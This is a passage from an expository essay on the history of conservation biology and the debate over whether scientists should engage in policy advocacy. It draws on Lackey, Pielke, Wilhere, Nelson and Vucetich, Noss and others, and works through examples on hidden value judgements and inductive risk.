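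Much of the money came from outside the universities. Meine writes that foundations and scientific organizations changed their priorities to support the new field and paid for students, academic programs and field projects, but that this support was highly vulnerable to budget cuts. The best-documented case is a fellowship for scientists who have just finished their doctorates. David Smith, founder of the Cedar Tree Foundation, established the fellowship in 1998 with a grant to The Nature Conservancy, a large American charity that protects land. The Conservancy ran it for six years, supporting 34 fellows and giving them mentors from its staff. The society took over in 2005. Fewer than six fellows a year is small compared with 2,500 professors, but the fellowship paid for applied work at a stage when most biologists need to publish academic papers to get a job.

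### "Old wine in a new bottle"

Wildlife managers complained that little of this was new. They had been studying how to sustain animal populations for fifty years, and some said the founders were putting "old wine in a new bottle" and ignoring what foresters and managers had learned. They had a good case about the name, since Paul Errington and Frederick Hamerstrom had described wildlife management as conservation biology in 1937, when it was itself a young profession. *Conservation Biology and the Evolution of a Land Ethic* makes the larger claim that Leopold had proposed most of what the new field endorsed. Two of his former students, Frederick Hamerstrom and his wife Frances, had put those ideas into practice in their work on harriers and prairie chickens.

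Soulé had tried to answer this complaint in advance. In 1985 he wrote that forestry, fisheries and wildlife management concentrate on a few valuable species, such as deer, waterfowl and timber trees, out of the millions that exist. He granted that many managers personally shared Leopold's ethic, but said most of their budgets had to go to commercial and recreational uses.

The Hamerstroms don't fit this description very well, since the harrier is a hawk that people don't hunt for food. But Soulé's claim was about where a whole profession spent its money, and one couple's work can't refute it. The founders also brought in theory that the older profession had used little, mainly island biogeography and the genetics of small populations. So the managers were right that the aim was old, but wrong if they meant that the science was old too. Meine also records a complaint that the North Americans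 in the new field were indifferent to the conservation traditions of other countries. The complaint has some support, since their journal had almost the same title as the English journal, which was some eighteen years older.

Other critics, in universities and government agencies, said the field was not rigorous. They thought it relied too much on theory and models and had too few data and techniques to be of practical use, and they suspected it was a fad that would end when the grants did. The criticism was partly fair, since Franklin's figure of 500 came from the bristles of fruit flies, and managers were soon applying it to animals that nobody had studied genetically. But this objection is hard to reconcile with the wildlife managers' complaint that conservation biology was just wildlife management under another name, because in that case it would have had plenty of field data and less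 theory.

Ehrenfeld replied in 1992 that conservation biology "is not defined by a discipline but by its goal", which was to halt or repair the damage people were doing to ecosystems and species. He thought it difficult, even hypocritical, for specialists to carry on as usual in a world that was falling apart.

Ehrenfeld's definition is a good answer to the complaint that the field is a mixture, because a shared problem is a good reason for a geneticist and an economist to work together. It doesn't answer the charge of weak methods, because a goal can't make a model accurate, and a field without methods of its own has to take its standards of proof from the sciences it draws on. The definition also has an odd consequence. If two biologists carry out identical surveys of the same owls, one to save the forest and the other because a timber company wants to know where it may log, only the first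 is doing conservation biology, although their data are equally good.

Both sides were doing what Gieryn calls boundary work, marking off their own field from its rivals. The founders described their subject differently to different critics, much as Tyndall did. They stressed new theory and a concern for every species when comparing themselves with wildlife managers, and the emergency when academics questioned their rigour. Their critics also had students and grants to protect, since a new department of conservation biology might take both from an old department of wildlife or ecology. These motives don't show that either side was insincere or wrong, but they do explain why the quarrel was so much about names and definitions, even though few of the disputed points would have changed how anyone surveyed wildlife.

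The founders won the argument about whether the field should exist, but later work gave a better answer to doubts about its rigour. An assessment in the National Academies' *Nature and Human Society* (1997) reported that a "flux-of-nature" view, in which disturbance is normal, had displaced the older idea of a balance of nature. Conservation biologists would have had little reason to give up such an appealing idea if their field existed only to promote a cause.

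### The move toward policy

The textbook chapter *The Scientific Dimension of Conservation* gives the society's first mission as "to help develop the scientific and technical means" for protecting, maintaining and restoring life on Earth. On a narrow reading, this committed members to providing tools for other people to use. The board then spent more than a decade discussing whether to open an office in or near Washington. It agreed in June 2000, and the executive office opened in Arlington, Virginia, on October 1, 2001.

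In 2004 the Society for Conservation Biology asked its members to comment on a draft statement of values, which it then renamed a code of ethics. Of the 93 people whose comments the society counted, 18 approved the draft as it was, and 75 supported its spirit but wanted changes. Sixty-three of the 93 were from the United States. The comments appear in the society's *Revision of SCB Code of Ethics (Statement of Values)* (2004).

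The draft called on members to "encourage" the use of reliable information and rigorous methods in decisions about biodiversity. The revised text told them to "advocate" it, but the change was less dramatic than it looks. Several people had asked for a stronger verb, but another had only pointed out that the preamble already contained "encourage", so the society was encouraging its members to encourage. Nor is this policy advocacy in the usual sense, since someone can insist on rigorous methods and have no view on whether a forest should be logged.

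The next clause did take a side, since the draft placed the burden of proof on anyone proposing a potentially harmful action. One member objected that California law does the opposite, requiring the government to have substantial evidence of harm before it can refuse a project. Another, who worked as a mountain biking advocate, pointed out that every trail does some damage, and that science can measure the damage but not determine how much is acceptable. The two members revising the text, Beier and Erica Fleishman, replaced the sentence about the burden of proof with an instruction to encourage the precautionary principle. But they explained in a note that they understood the principle to include the same burden of proof, so the disputed value judgement remained in the code, though readers were less likely to notice it.

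Members also disagreed openly about advocacy. One wrote that colleges in their region taught students to avoid it to protect their careers, and that policy often has to be made before the science is complete. Another observed that activism by scientists had already caused major disagreement in similar societies, but thought biologists would be foolish to stay out of public policy.

The board went further in a plan it approved in July 2005, the Society for Conservation Biology's *SCB Strategic Plan, 2006-2010*. The mission became advancing "the science and practice" of conservation, which several members had asked for the year before. The plan also set out five values for the society and its members, in which most of Soulé's normative postulates are recognizable. Soulé had kept statements of value apart from claims about how nature works, but the board combined them in its first value, that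 the diversity of organisms, ecological complexity and evolution "have value and are necessary to support all species including our own". The claim that they are necessary is factual, and it is doubtful if it means that people need every species. The board also left out intrinsic value and added a political principle not on Soulé's list, that all people and governments are responsible for maintaining biodiversity.

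The board said these values required the society to "engage actively in policy". It wanted the society to provide rigorous, objective analysis, and it wanted powerful institutions to come to the society for information that would help them solve problems "in a way that serves our values". These aims are compatible as long as the analysis favours conservation, but the plan gave no guidance for cases where it did not.

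In January 2007 the society hired its first policy director, John Fitzgerald. The board and its policy committee chose five subjects for the policy program, including climate change, international treaties and scientific integrity in government decisions. The program's stated goal was to inform policy with science.

The Society for Conservation Biology's North American section now does much more than inform. In 2025 it campaigned against proposed changes to the rules under the Endangered Species Act, amendments to the Marine Mammal Protection Act, and the repeal of a rule protecting about 58.5 million acres of national forest. It asked supporters to call their representatives in Congress and gave them scripts.

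Beier, writing for the Endangered Species Coalition as the society's president, claimed that supermajorities of members had consistently supported activism and advocacy. The claim is believable but weak evidence of what conservation scientists in general think, because people who dislike advocacy are less likely to join a society that practises it and more likely to leave.

### A smaller society in a larger field

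The society has lost more than half its members since 2005, when it had over 9,000 in 120 countries. It now has about 3,000 by its North American section's count, or more than 4,000 according to *Society for Conservation Biology*, a page by the US members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature. The counts may differ because in 2024 the society introduced a separate category of associate members, which it describes in *Renew Your Membership / Rejoin SCB*.

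Carroll (2014) reports in *Can a Conservation‐Oriented Scientific Society Remain Relevant in the 21st Century?* that membership had fallen by over a third in five years. Advocacy is an obvious possible cause, but Carroll gives more ordinary ones. Academics could read the journal online through their universities, so they no longer had to join to get it. More conferences were competing for the same people, and dues had risen. The society had also tried to become global by creating seven regional sections and moving its annual meeting around the world, and many scientists in government agencies could not afford the travel. Beier, who supported going global, had made the same point about travel three years earlier.

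In Carroll's comparison with other societies, membership of the Ecological Society of America, judged by its income from dues, held steady over the same period, while the Wildlife Society's fell sharply and then stabilized. If general trends alone explained the losses, the Ecological Society should have lost members too, although Carroll notes that small societies have been hit harder than large ones. The comparison can't rule out that advocacy drove some people away.

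The field itself did not shrink. The society lost members partly because universities had taken over things it used to provide, such as access to the journal and a place to meet colleagues. The quarrel with wildlife management has also faded, at least in some departments. The University of Minnesota's *Conservation Sciences (Twin Cities)* lists 26 doctoral students by track within a single program, with 11 in conservation science, 13 in fisheries and aquatic biology, and two in wildlife ecology and management. In *Foundations of Conservation Biology*, Brawn, Fleishman and Meine (2026) include more than a century of earlier writing in their guide to the field's classic literature, so this older work is now part of the curriculum.

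The field gained this acceptance largely because it drew on genetics and ecology, which were already respected, and because its training was in demand. Zoos, agencies and conservation charities wanted people with this training, and students wanted to take it. Universities accepted the field without proof that conservation biologists were better at saving species than the managers before them, and for a long time there was little systematic evidence either way. In 2011, more than twenty years after the Bozeman meeting, Beier was still asking the society to support research into which conservation measures work.

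## The case for keeping policy advocacy out of the science

In 2007, the Society for Conservation Biology hired its first policy director, and its journal published an essay opposing the kind of advocacy the director was hired to do. *Science, Scientists, and Policy Advocacy* (Lackey 2007) argues that scientists who advocate their policy preferences risk making science marginal to public decisions. Robert Lackey, a fisheries biologist who worked on salmon policy at the US Environmental Protection Agency in Oregon, still thought scientists had a duty to explain their findings to officials, especially when taxpayers had funded the work, and to speak up when others misused it.

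He objected to what he called "normative science", meaning science that someone develops, presents or interprets with a particular policy in mind, usually without saying so. He considered this stealth policy advocacy, even when the scientist does it by accident. Officials who read such work take it as a finding and don't realize that it also contains a recommendation.

Lackey thinks much of the problem lies in single words. In *Normative Science*, Lackey (2004) told fisheries scientists to replace "degradation", "improvement", "good" and "poor" with "change", "increase" and "decrease". He particularly disliked "ecosystem health". A malarial swamp and the rice paddy that replaces it can each count as healthy, depending on what the speaker wants from the land.

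Lackey's list of the preferences commonly hidden in ecological papers is very close to Soulé's normative postulates, but adds that native species are better than introduced ones. Soulé had labelled his postulates as values, and Lackey objected mainly to papers that assume them without saying so. Chan (2008), in *Value and Advocacy in Conservation Biology*, took "objective scientists" to be asking the field to give up its commitment to the value of biodiversity. Lackey's argument doesn't require that, because a biologist can care a great deal about salmon and still report the count in neutral words.

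Lackey is inconsistent about open advocacy. Near the start of his 2007 essay he calls it inappropriate, but at the end he takes a position that is easier to defend, which is that scientists who choose to advocate should announce that they have stepped out of their scientific role.

### Pielke's four roles

Roger Pielke Jr., a policy scholar then at the University of Colorado, described the possible roles in more detail in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, distinguishing the pure scientist, the science arbiter, the issue advocate and the honest broker. In a dispute over a dam that blocks salmon, a pure scientist would only publish research on how salmon navigate. A science arbiter would answer officials' factual questions, such as how many more fish would get upstream without the dam. An issue advocate would campaign to remove the dam. An honest broker would set out several options, such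 as removing the dam, building a fish ladder, trucking young fish past the dam or leaving it alone, and explain the likely effects of each on fish and electricity.

Pielke accepted all four roles, including open advocacy, but he objected to advocates who claim to be arbiters. *The Science Police*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes a comment he left in 2005 for Gavin Schmidt, a NASA climate scientist who had helped to start a blog correcting errors about climate change. Pielke's complaint was "that you act politically but claim not to be". Schmidt and his colleagues rejected this. They thought Pielke was trying to push them out of public debate while politicians and industry-funded groups were distorting their field.

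They had a point, since correcting a false statement nearly always helps one side, and Lackey considered such corrections a duty. So a statement that helps one side is stealth advocacy only if it also contains a preference that the reader can't see.

### One finding in three wordings

Suppose biologists count the adult chub, a native fish, in a river below a dam. They find 12,000 in 2015 and 7,200 in 2025. Over the same years, introduced bass have become common, and anglers now travel to catch them.

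A neutral report would be: "Adult chub fell from 12,000 in 2015 to 7,200 in 2025, about 5% a year." To accept this, a reader needs to trust only two counts and a calculation.

The sentence "The river has degraded since 2015, with adult chub falling from 12,000 to 7,200" contains a hidden value judgment in the word "degraded." To accept the sentence, the reader has to accept that the river was better in 2015. A bass angler would disagree but couldn't refute that claim with a measurement, because it isn't based on one. The word also makes removing the dam sound like a repair, when it is one choice among several.

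The third version is an open conditional: "If the aim is to have at least 5,000 adult chub in 2035, the decline must slow to about 3.6% a year." It follows from

$$7{,}200 \times (1 - r)^{10} \ge 5{,}000,$$

where $r$ is the yearly rate of decline. At the present 5%, about 4,300 chub would remain. The reader has to accept the arithmetic and the simplification that the rate stays constant, but not the aim. The angler can agree with the whole sentence and still prefer bass.

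The conditional statement is more useful to an official than the neutral report, but its target of 5,000 can also hide a preference. A target of 6,000 would require slowing the decline to 1.8% a year, while a target of 4,000 would require no action. A biologist who reports only one target has partly chosen the policy.

A reader of an essay by Lackey objected that "degrade" can be a factual word if the writer says which species' habitat is meant. The reader is right, and Lackey largely concedes the point when he writes that a clear-cut forest is worse for spotted owls and better for black-tailed deer. Biologists can test whether a habitat is "degraded for chub." The problem arises when writers call a habitat "degraded" without naming the species.

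### Facts alone do not yield a policy

Lackey's main argument is that science deals with what is, and policy with what ought to be, so no prediction about salmon can settle whether to remove a dam. The logic is sound, and Soulé's two lists of postulates already reflected it. But although the argument shows that a recommendation needs a value judgement, it doesn't show that it's wrong for a biologist to supply one openly.

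Sometimes everyone involved already wants the same thing. Pielke's example is a group of people who learn that a tornado is coming. They all want to live, so they need little more than the forecast to decide what to do. He contrasts this with the debate over abortion, which more information rarely settles. Most of the disputes that worry Lackey, such as those over logging and dams, are more like the abortion debate.

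In other cases the law supplies the value. In 2012 George Wilhere, a biologist at Washington State's wildlife department, criticized the scientists who had reviewed the government's recovery plan for the northern spotted owl. He thought they had inadvertently advocated a policy by putting the owl's protection first, and he suggested that different groups should review the science and the policy. Carlos Carroll and colleagues disagreed, arguing that a review under the Endangered Species Act takes place within value judgements already written into the law (recounted in Treves, Paquet and colleagues, 2021, *Transparency About Values and Assertions of Fact in Natural Resource Management*). That seems right about whether the owl should survive, but it doesn't settle how certain the owl's survival has to be.

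### Scientists have no special authority over values

In *The How-Much-Is-Enough Myth*, Wilhere (2008) argued that no number of animals makes survival certain, so choosing the survival probability used to define a minimum viable population means deciding how much risk people will accept.

Each further reduction in extinction risk costs more than the last. Wilhere cites an estimate that raising the northern spotted owl's probability of survival over 150 years from 0.90 to 0.91 would cost $1.4 billion, while raising it from 0.94 to 0.95 would cost $3.8 billion. An owl biologist can help estimate what another percentage point would require, but knows no more than anyone else about whether the money should go to owls or hospitals.

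Conservation biologists typically set the probability at 0.90 or 0.95. When the ecologist Mark Burgman asked roughly 1,250 college students to choose a probability, nearly all chose one of the same two figures. This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that biologists' attitudes to risk are not unusual. Wilhere argues that both groups chose these figures because neither had to pay.

He considered a hidden target much worse than a loaded word, because the target largely determines a study's estimate of how much land a species needs. He wanted scientists to report results for a range of targets, including some that make conservation biologists uncomfortable, and to work with economists on the cost of each. He thought they should then publish any recommendation elsewhere. The advice is fairly easy to follow, since a model that can produce an answer for one target can usually produce answers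 for several.

Wilhere accepts that the argument about authority does not bar biologists from promoting their values. Under that argument, their values count as much as other people's, and he calls promoting one's own values legitimate in a democracy. A biologist may campaign for owls just as a dentist may, but may not use expertise about owls to make the biologist's values count for more than the dentist's.

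### Trust as shared property

Few people know any biologist by name, so the public may judge biologists as a group. Lackey feared that some people already saw scientists as another lobby, and that careful scientists would lose credibility along with the rest.

If he is right, credibility has the same problem as a fishery open to all, where each boat keeps its catch but shares the damage to the stock. Suppose 1,000 biologists share the public's trust, and a misleading petition benefits the biologist who writes it by 5 units but harms the profession by 50. The writer bears only a thousandth of that harm, or 0.05 units, and so has good reason to go ahead. If all 1,000 do the same, each gains 5 units but loses 50.

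Unlike the other two, this argument depends on an empirical claim. It fails if advocacy does not lower trust, or lowers trust only in the advocate. Lackey relied on his long experience of policy disputes and offered no measurements, but other researchers have since tested the effect.

Accusing colleagues of stealth advocacy may also reduce public trust in scientists. In a 2010 book, Pielke described climate science as a "fully politicized enterprise", a description that included many researchers who had never advocated anything. Anyone who thinks the public judges scientists as a group should be wary of such broad charges.

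### Values in the choice of question

The hardest problem for this view is that a study can be worded neutrally without being neutral. Someone chose to count chub instead of bass, and to start in 2015. If there were only 6,000 chub in 1990, researchers could report just as neutrally that the population had grown by a fifth since then.

Lackey saw part of this himself, since he wrote that leaving introduced species out of a measure of diversity is a policy choice. In *Hunting Down the Chimera of Multiple Disciplinarity in Conservation Science*, Pooley, Mendelsohn and Milner-Gulland (2014) report a similar criticism, that measures such as "ecosystem integrity" look objective but depend on what their designers chose to include. Treves and colleagues object that even "natural resource", a term Lackey uses for his own profession, presupposes a human claim on nature. Philosophers who make the argument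 from inductive risk add that deciding how much evidence is enough also takes a value judgement.

Lackey answers that science, as a human activity, is never free of values, but that not all of it is therefore normative. He asks for work that is transparent, independent and reproducible. On this view, scientists' values may influence which questions they ask but not the answers they reach. A biologist who loves chub and an engineer who loves dams should arrive at the same count of 7,200 fish, and if the biologist gives the starting year, the engineer can look up an earlier one.

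Neutrality is a good defence of a single study but a weaker defence of a whole field. If most people who count fish are worried about native species, each of their papers can be neutral while the literature as a whole covers little else. Better wording won't correct that gap, which requires researchers with other interests who ask other questions.

The answer also leaves open what to do when a scientist can't avoid making a value choice. Many philosophers say the scientist should use the public's values. *Using Democratic Values in Science* (Schroeder 2016) points out that this can in effect require scientists to advocate policies they strongly oppose. Wilhere's range of targets avoids most of this difficulty, because the scientist doesn't have to pick a single target. But someone still has to decide where the range begins and ends, and a busy committee may look only at the middle.

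### The 2012 dispute over protecting half of nature

In 2010, governments meeting in Nagoya, Japan, agreed to protect 17% of land and 10% of coasts and seas by 2020. *Bolder thinking for conservation*, an editorial by Reed Noss, Paul Beier and eleven others published in *Conservation Biology* in February 2012, called these targets "woefully below" what most studies supported. Those studies suggested that between 25% and 75% of a typical region needs management mainly for conservation. Noss, Dobson and colleagues (2012) advised choosing a figure above the median, as a buffer against uncertainty, and described 50% as "scientifically defensible". They ended by saying that nature needs at least 50%, "and it is time we said so".

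In October Wilhere, Maguire and colleagues (2012) replied with *Conflation of values and science*. Wilhere's 2008 essay explains the reasoning behind the charge in that title. The studies that produced the range of 25% to 75% started from goals such as keeping viable populations of native species, and a different goal would give a different percentage. Choosing the high side of the median is a further judgement about how much land to set aside as insurance. Leona Svancara and Michael Scott, who both signed the reply, had worked with Noss on a 2005 review of conservation targets, which Wilhere's 2008 essay named among the papers that spread the myth.

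Noss and colleagues defended their position in the editorial itself, writing that experts can't escape their personal values whether they set a high target or a low one. They admitted that some conservationists might protect too much, but thought a bias towards economic growth was more common and made scientists timid. They were right that 17% is no more scientific than 50%, since it was a political compromise. But they acknowledged experts' values only in general terms, so the reader can't tell which value produced the 50%, and the closing sentence presents the figure as something nature requires. Both sides could probably have accepted the conditional claim that anyone who wants to keep viable populations of all native species, with a margin for error, should plan to protect about half of a typical region.

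Noss later made a similar point. In *How percentage-protected targets can support positive biodiversity outcomes*, Carroll and Noss (2022) cite Wilhere as a critic and say that percentage targets "combine values and science". They compare these targets with climate policy, where governments decide how much warming to tolerate and scientists estimate the emissions cuts this requires. They concede that biodiversity has no single measure comparable to global temperature, and that a worldwide percentage will be too low for some regions.

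Campaigners have been slower to distinguish scientific findings from policy choices. Governments have since adopted a target of protecting 30% of land and sea by 2030, and Blue Marine Foundation's *Eight things you should know about 30 x 30* (2025) describes it as "a scientific, not a political target". *Defining ‘science-based targets’* argues instead that any target used in policy is a social and political choice, although science can inform it. The second view is more accurate, because research can estimate what protecting 30% of the sea would save, but governments still have to decide whether that is enough.

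## The case for open advocacy by scientists

Lackey thought scientists who advocate should announce that they have stepped out of their scientific role, but many of his colleagues think scientists can advocate within it. *On Advocacy by Environmental Scientists* (2009), by the philosopher Michael Nelson and the wolf biologist John Vucetich, is the most systematic defence of this view. Nelson and Vucetich collected the published arguments for and against advocacy and rewrote each one as premises and a conclusion. They found fault with almost all of them, including two of the three in favour of advocacy. They accepted the third, which holds that scientists are citizens first and that citizens have a duty to advocate.

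They used the word "advocate" broadly, to cover people who promote or develop a policy and also people who only assess one, because an assessment often favours a policy without the assessor noticing. On this definition, even Pielke's honest broker, who compares several options for a dam and picks none, is an advocate. Their conclusion is therefore easier to accept than it sounds, and part of the disagreement with Lackey is about what "advocate" means.

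### The arguments against advocacy

The arguments against advocacy share two premises, that scientists have a duty to serve society as scientists and that advocacy conflicts with some part of science, and the conclusion that scientists should not advocate. Nelson and Vucetich listed eleven versions of the second premise, which concern credibility, the nature of science and the practical demands of research.

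One objection to advocacy is that some scientists do it badly. Nelson and Vucetich reply that avoiding it for this reason is like giving up research because some researchers cheat. Another objection is that advocacy always damages a scientist's credibility. They respond that E. O. Wilson, Stuart Pimm and Jane Lubchenco, all eminent biologists, campaigned and kept their reputations.

The more cautious claim, that advocacy puts credibility at risk, is harder to dismiss, since three famous people may have had reputations strong enough to protect them. Nelson and Vucetich answer that only other scientists can judge scientific credibility, because only they can tell whether, say, a sample was large enough. They add that scientists rarely hold honest advocacy against a colleague. This may be true, but Lackey feared that officials and the public would stop listening, which they can do without knowing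 anything about sample sizes. Nelson and Vucetich also cite surveys suggesting that the public doesn't mind advocacy, so this part of the dispute depends on evidence about trust.

Another objection to advocacy is that science must be neutral. Nelson and Vucetich reply that whether neutrality is right depends on the issue, not the speaker, since anyone may be neutral about strawberry ice cream but nobody should be neutral about child abuse. They compare the scientist to a judge, who should favour justice but neither party, and who still has to rule. They add that a scientist who stays silent usually helps whichever policy the powerful already support.

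The child abuse example works because almost everyone condemns child abuse, but it helps less in a dispute between people who want chub in a river and people who want bass. A judge also applies laws that other people wrote and generally stays out of campaigns to change them, which is closer to Lackey's idea of a scientist than to the advocates' idea.

Supporters of open advocacy are more convincing about uncertainty. A policy can be clearly worthwhile even when some of the facts are in doubt. A biologist may not know whether a fish population will last thirty years or sixty, and still know that a cheap repair to a fish ladder would help it. Some opponents say that scientists should speak only when they are nearly sure, but that is seldom possible with policy.

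The practical objections are that advocacy takes time, requires new skills and can anger the agency that pays for the research. Nelson and Vucetich accept these as reasons to choose causes carefully, but not to avoid advocacy altogether.

Nelson and Vucetich's best point is that opponents of advocacy leave out a necessary premise, that its harm to science outweighs any good it may do. They thought nobody had shown this, but they didn't measure the benefits either. They put the burden of proof on opponents because they believed that scientists already have a duty to advocate.

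### Citizens first, scientists second

One popular argument for that duty is that science and advocacy are both full of values, so scientists are inevitably advocates. Nelson and Vucetich reject it because sharing one trait doesn't imply sharing another, just as birds and bats both fly but bats don't lay eggs. Nelson and Vucetich aren't entirely consistent, since they also say that selecting and interpreting facts makes advocacy nearly unavoidable.

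A better argument is that scientists can do harm by staying silent. The chemist Sherwood Rowland campaigned against chlorofluorocarbons before anyone was certain what the loss of ozone would do, because he thought the possible consequences were too severe to justify waiting. Nelson and Vucetich largely agree with this argument but think it is too narrow, because it applies only when a scientist fears great harm to society.

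Their own argument is that scientists should advocate because they are citizens, and good citizens should promote, as well as they can, what they have reason to think is right. Scientists' knowledge and training also make them unusually useful in policy debates. Advocacy may sometimes interfere with their scientific work, but rarely seriously enough to override the duty to advocate.

Nelson and Vucetich call the premise about good citizens uncontroversial, but many people think a good citizen may vote, pay taxes and leave campaigning to others. The claim about "a few occasions" matters more, and they don't count those occasions. Someone who believes, as Lackey did, that advocacy by some scientists reduces trust in all scientists would expect such occasions to be common.

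The argument also leaves open whether scientists should advocate as scientists. L. A. Nielsen wrote in 2001 that professionals should advocate as plain citizens, without using their special influence. Nelson and Vucetich say this is like telling philanthropists to support their causes without using their money. But many democracies limit what rich people can spend on elections, to curb a similar influence. Wilhere's rule is more useful here. It gives extra weight to a biologist's expertise but not to the biologist's values.

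### Open advocacy in practice

Nelson and Vucetich set two conditions that help to keep knowledge and preferences apart. Advocacy is justified if the advocate presents the whole argument clearly, including its value premises. It is transparent if the advocate uses the arguments they believe are sound, even when others would be more persuasive. A justified case for removing a dam might say that removal would let the chub recover, that a native fish matters more here than bass fishing, and that the town should therefore remove the dam. An angler can accept the first premise and reject the second. A biologist who thinks the dam brings in more tourists than a free river would, but tells the town council the opposite to win votes, is not being transparent.

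Reed Noss, who later led the call to protect half of nature, had described a similar practice in *Values Are a Good Thing in Conservation Biology*, published in the same 2007 issue of *Conservation Biology* as Lackey's essay. He wrote that developers had destroyed his favourite childhood places, which made him want to defend nature, and that too few scientists admit to such motives. He thought that the goals of conservation depend on values, but that finding the best way to reach those goals is a scientific problem. He therefore wanted biologists to be willing to tell officials that, to reach goals a and b, they should choose option c. He accepted that this was advocacy, writing that "whenever we recommend, we advocate." In his view, scientists who only list the options are assuming that officials understand the science and will act in the public interest, and he doubted both.

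It is hard to object to this if the goals come from a law or from the officials themselves, because it is a conditional statement, like the one about keeping 5,000 chub, with a recommendation attached. But Noss also wanted biologists to argue for the goals, on behalf of "voiceless, nonvoting creatures". He didn't always follow his formula, since the 2012 editorial didn't tie its 50% to a stated goal.

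Chan answered both Noss and Lackey by separating values from trade-offs. In Chan's view, biologists should argue openly that biodiversity matters, but they shouldn't suggest that science can weigh it against other things, such as fishing jobs. They should recommend a policy as scientists only when the alternatives involve the same sacrifices and differ in how well they work. If a fish ladder and a truck cost the same and harm nobody, a biologist can recommend whichever gets more fish past the dam. Few real choices are that simple, so biologists who followed Chan's rule would seldom recommend policies, though they would speak often about the value of nature.

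*Conservation Biology and Four Types of Advocacy*, by Peter Brussard, the society's first secretary-treasurer, and John Tull, appeared in the same 2007 issue and made advocacy sound more ordinary. It used the term "professional advocacy" for biologists informing officials and the public about their own area of expertise. The other three types are advocacy for science, for ecosystem services (the benefits people get from nature, such as pollination) and for the natural world. Most of what Brussard and Tull describe under these headings is not policy advocacy in the usual sense, and Lackey could have agreed to nearly all of it. For example, biologists might explain why science is never certain, tell Texans that bats save cotton growers in one area $741,000 a year by eating pests, or fight to keep field courses at their universities.

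Brussard and Tull's best example of professional advocacy involves the Carson wandering skipper, a rare butterfly that biologists had found on the route of a planned freeway bypass in Nevada. The US Fish and Wildlife Service required the state's transportation department to deal with the butterfly before building. Brussard and Tull monitored the site for two years and found that the butterfly had already disappeared from it, but discovered two other populations about 50 and 70 miles away.

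When they negotiated on the Service's behalf, they separated what they knew, what they thought likely and what was only their opinion. They knew that two populations survived. They thought it very likely that the butterfly would go extinct without active management. In their opinion, highway money should help conserve it, even though the planned road had not caused the loss. They got $200,000 and credited the clear labelling, though the Service's power to hold up the road probably helped too.

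Clear labelling doesn't protect scientists from powerful opponents. Brussard and Tull also describe the Fish Passage Center, whose staff counted fish at dams on the Snake and Columbia rivers. After a federal judge used the center's data and recommendations to order more water released for fish, Senator Larry Craig of Idaho moved to end its funding. An appeals court temporarily blocked the cut. The case doesn't show whether Craig would have tried to end the funding if the center had supplied only data.

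### How much evidence is enough

Garrard, Fidler and colleagues wrote *Beyond Advocacy* (2016) for conservation scientists who stay out of public debate because they are afraid of crossing a line. The paper answers three objections to advocacy. The first is that it damages scientists' credibility, but they find little evidence of harm among academics and argue that the main risk comes from poorly supported claims. The second is that scientists should leave advocacy to charities. They reply that charities now concentrate on climate change and favour popular animals when they do turn to species. The third objection, which they consider the most basic, is that scientists should keep values out of their work. They answer that a scientist can't even decide whether a population is declining without making a value judgement.

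*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner 1953) contains the best-known version of the argument from inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

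Suppose that a fish population is shrinking by 2.8% a year, and that biologists can estimate its trend with a standard error, or typical miss, of 2.5 percentage points. They use a one-sided test, which looks only for a decline, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if the population is really stable. Their chance of detecting the decline, which statisticians call the power of the test, is

$$\text{power} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{s} - z_\alpha\right),$$

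where $d$ is the true decline, $s$ is the standard error, $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$, and $z_\alpha$ is the cutoff that gives a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$. For a rate of 5% the cutoff is 1.645, and the power is $\Phi(1.12 - 1.645)$, or 30%. The biologists will miss 70% of declines like this one, because they won't report a decline unless their estimate is at least 4.1% a year. If they accept 20% false alarms, the cutoff falls to 0.842, an estimate of 2.1% is enough, and the power rises to about 61%.

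Biologists can't choose a false-alarm rate by statistics alone. Imagine 1,000 populations, of which 100 are declining at the same rate and the others are stable. A strict test, with a 5% false-alarm rate, finds 30 of the declines and raises 45 false alarms. A looser test, with a 20% rate, finds 61 and raises 180. The looser test catches 31 more declines but raises 135 more false alarms, each of which might close a fishery needlessly. It is the better choice only if missing a decline, and perhaps losing the species, is more than about 4.4 times as bad as a needless closure. If half of the populations were declining, the looser test would be better even if a missed decline were only half as bad as a needless closure. A biologist who uses 5% out of habit is therefore also making a judgment about how bad one error is compared with the other.

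Better data reduce the problem. Halving the standard error, which takes roughly four times as much survey work, would raise the power to 72% without increasing false alarms. But surveys cost money, and the biologists would still have to decide whether a 28% miss rate was acceptable.

Critics usually object that scientists can report the estimate with its error and let officials decide what to do. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct, which again requires a value judgement. His reply is not very satisfying, because a biologist who reports "2.8%, give or take 2.5" has left the choice between closing the fishery and waiting almost entirely to someone else. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with the critics who faulted Rudner's argument, but thinks that scientists who advise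 governments still have to make value judgements for practical reasons.

A better reply, from the philosopher Heather Douglas, is that scientists make risky choices before they have any probability to report. Her 2000 paper *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* discusses a 1978 experiment in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a pollutant. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of rat liver at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990 seven of them, working at the paper industry's request, couldn't agree on how to classify the slides and decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules as a result. Calling doubtful slides harmless puts public health at risk, while calling them cancerous risks needless costs to industry. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally help, but the higher doses had left damage that the pathologists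 could recognize. A biologist surveying owls at night faces a similar choice about a faint call.

Douglas argues that scientists may let their values affect how much evidence they require, but may not treat those values as evidence that a claim is true.

The argument from inductive risk shows that scientists can't avoid every value judgement when they decide whether a population is declining. Lackey could accept this, since he never thought science was free of values. But the argument doesn't show that scientists should campaign. A biologist can publish the results at both the 5% and 20% thresholds and explain what each kind of error would mean, without advocating a policy. Odenbaugh (2003), in *Values, Advocacy and Conservation Biology*, supports advocacy but argues more generally that a science can be full of values without its members having a duty to promote them, because the values might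 be wrong or the advocacy might do more harm than good.

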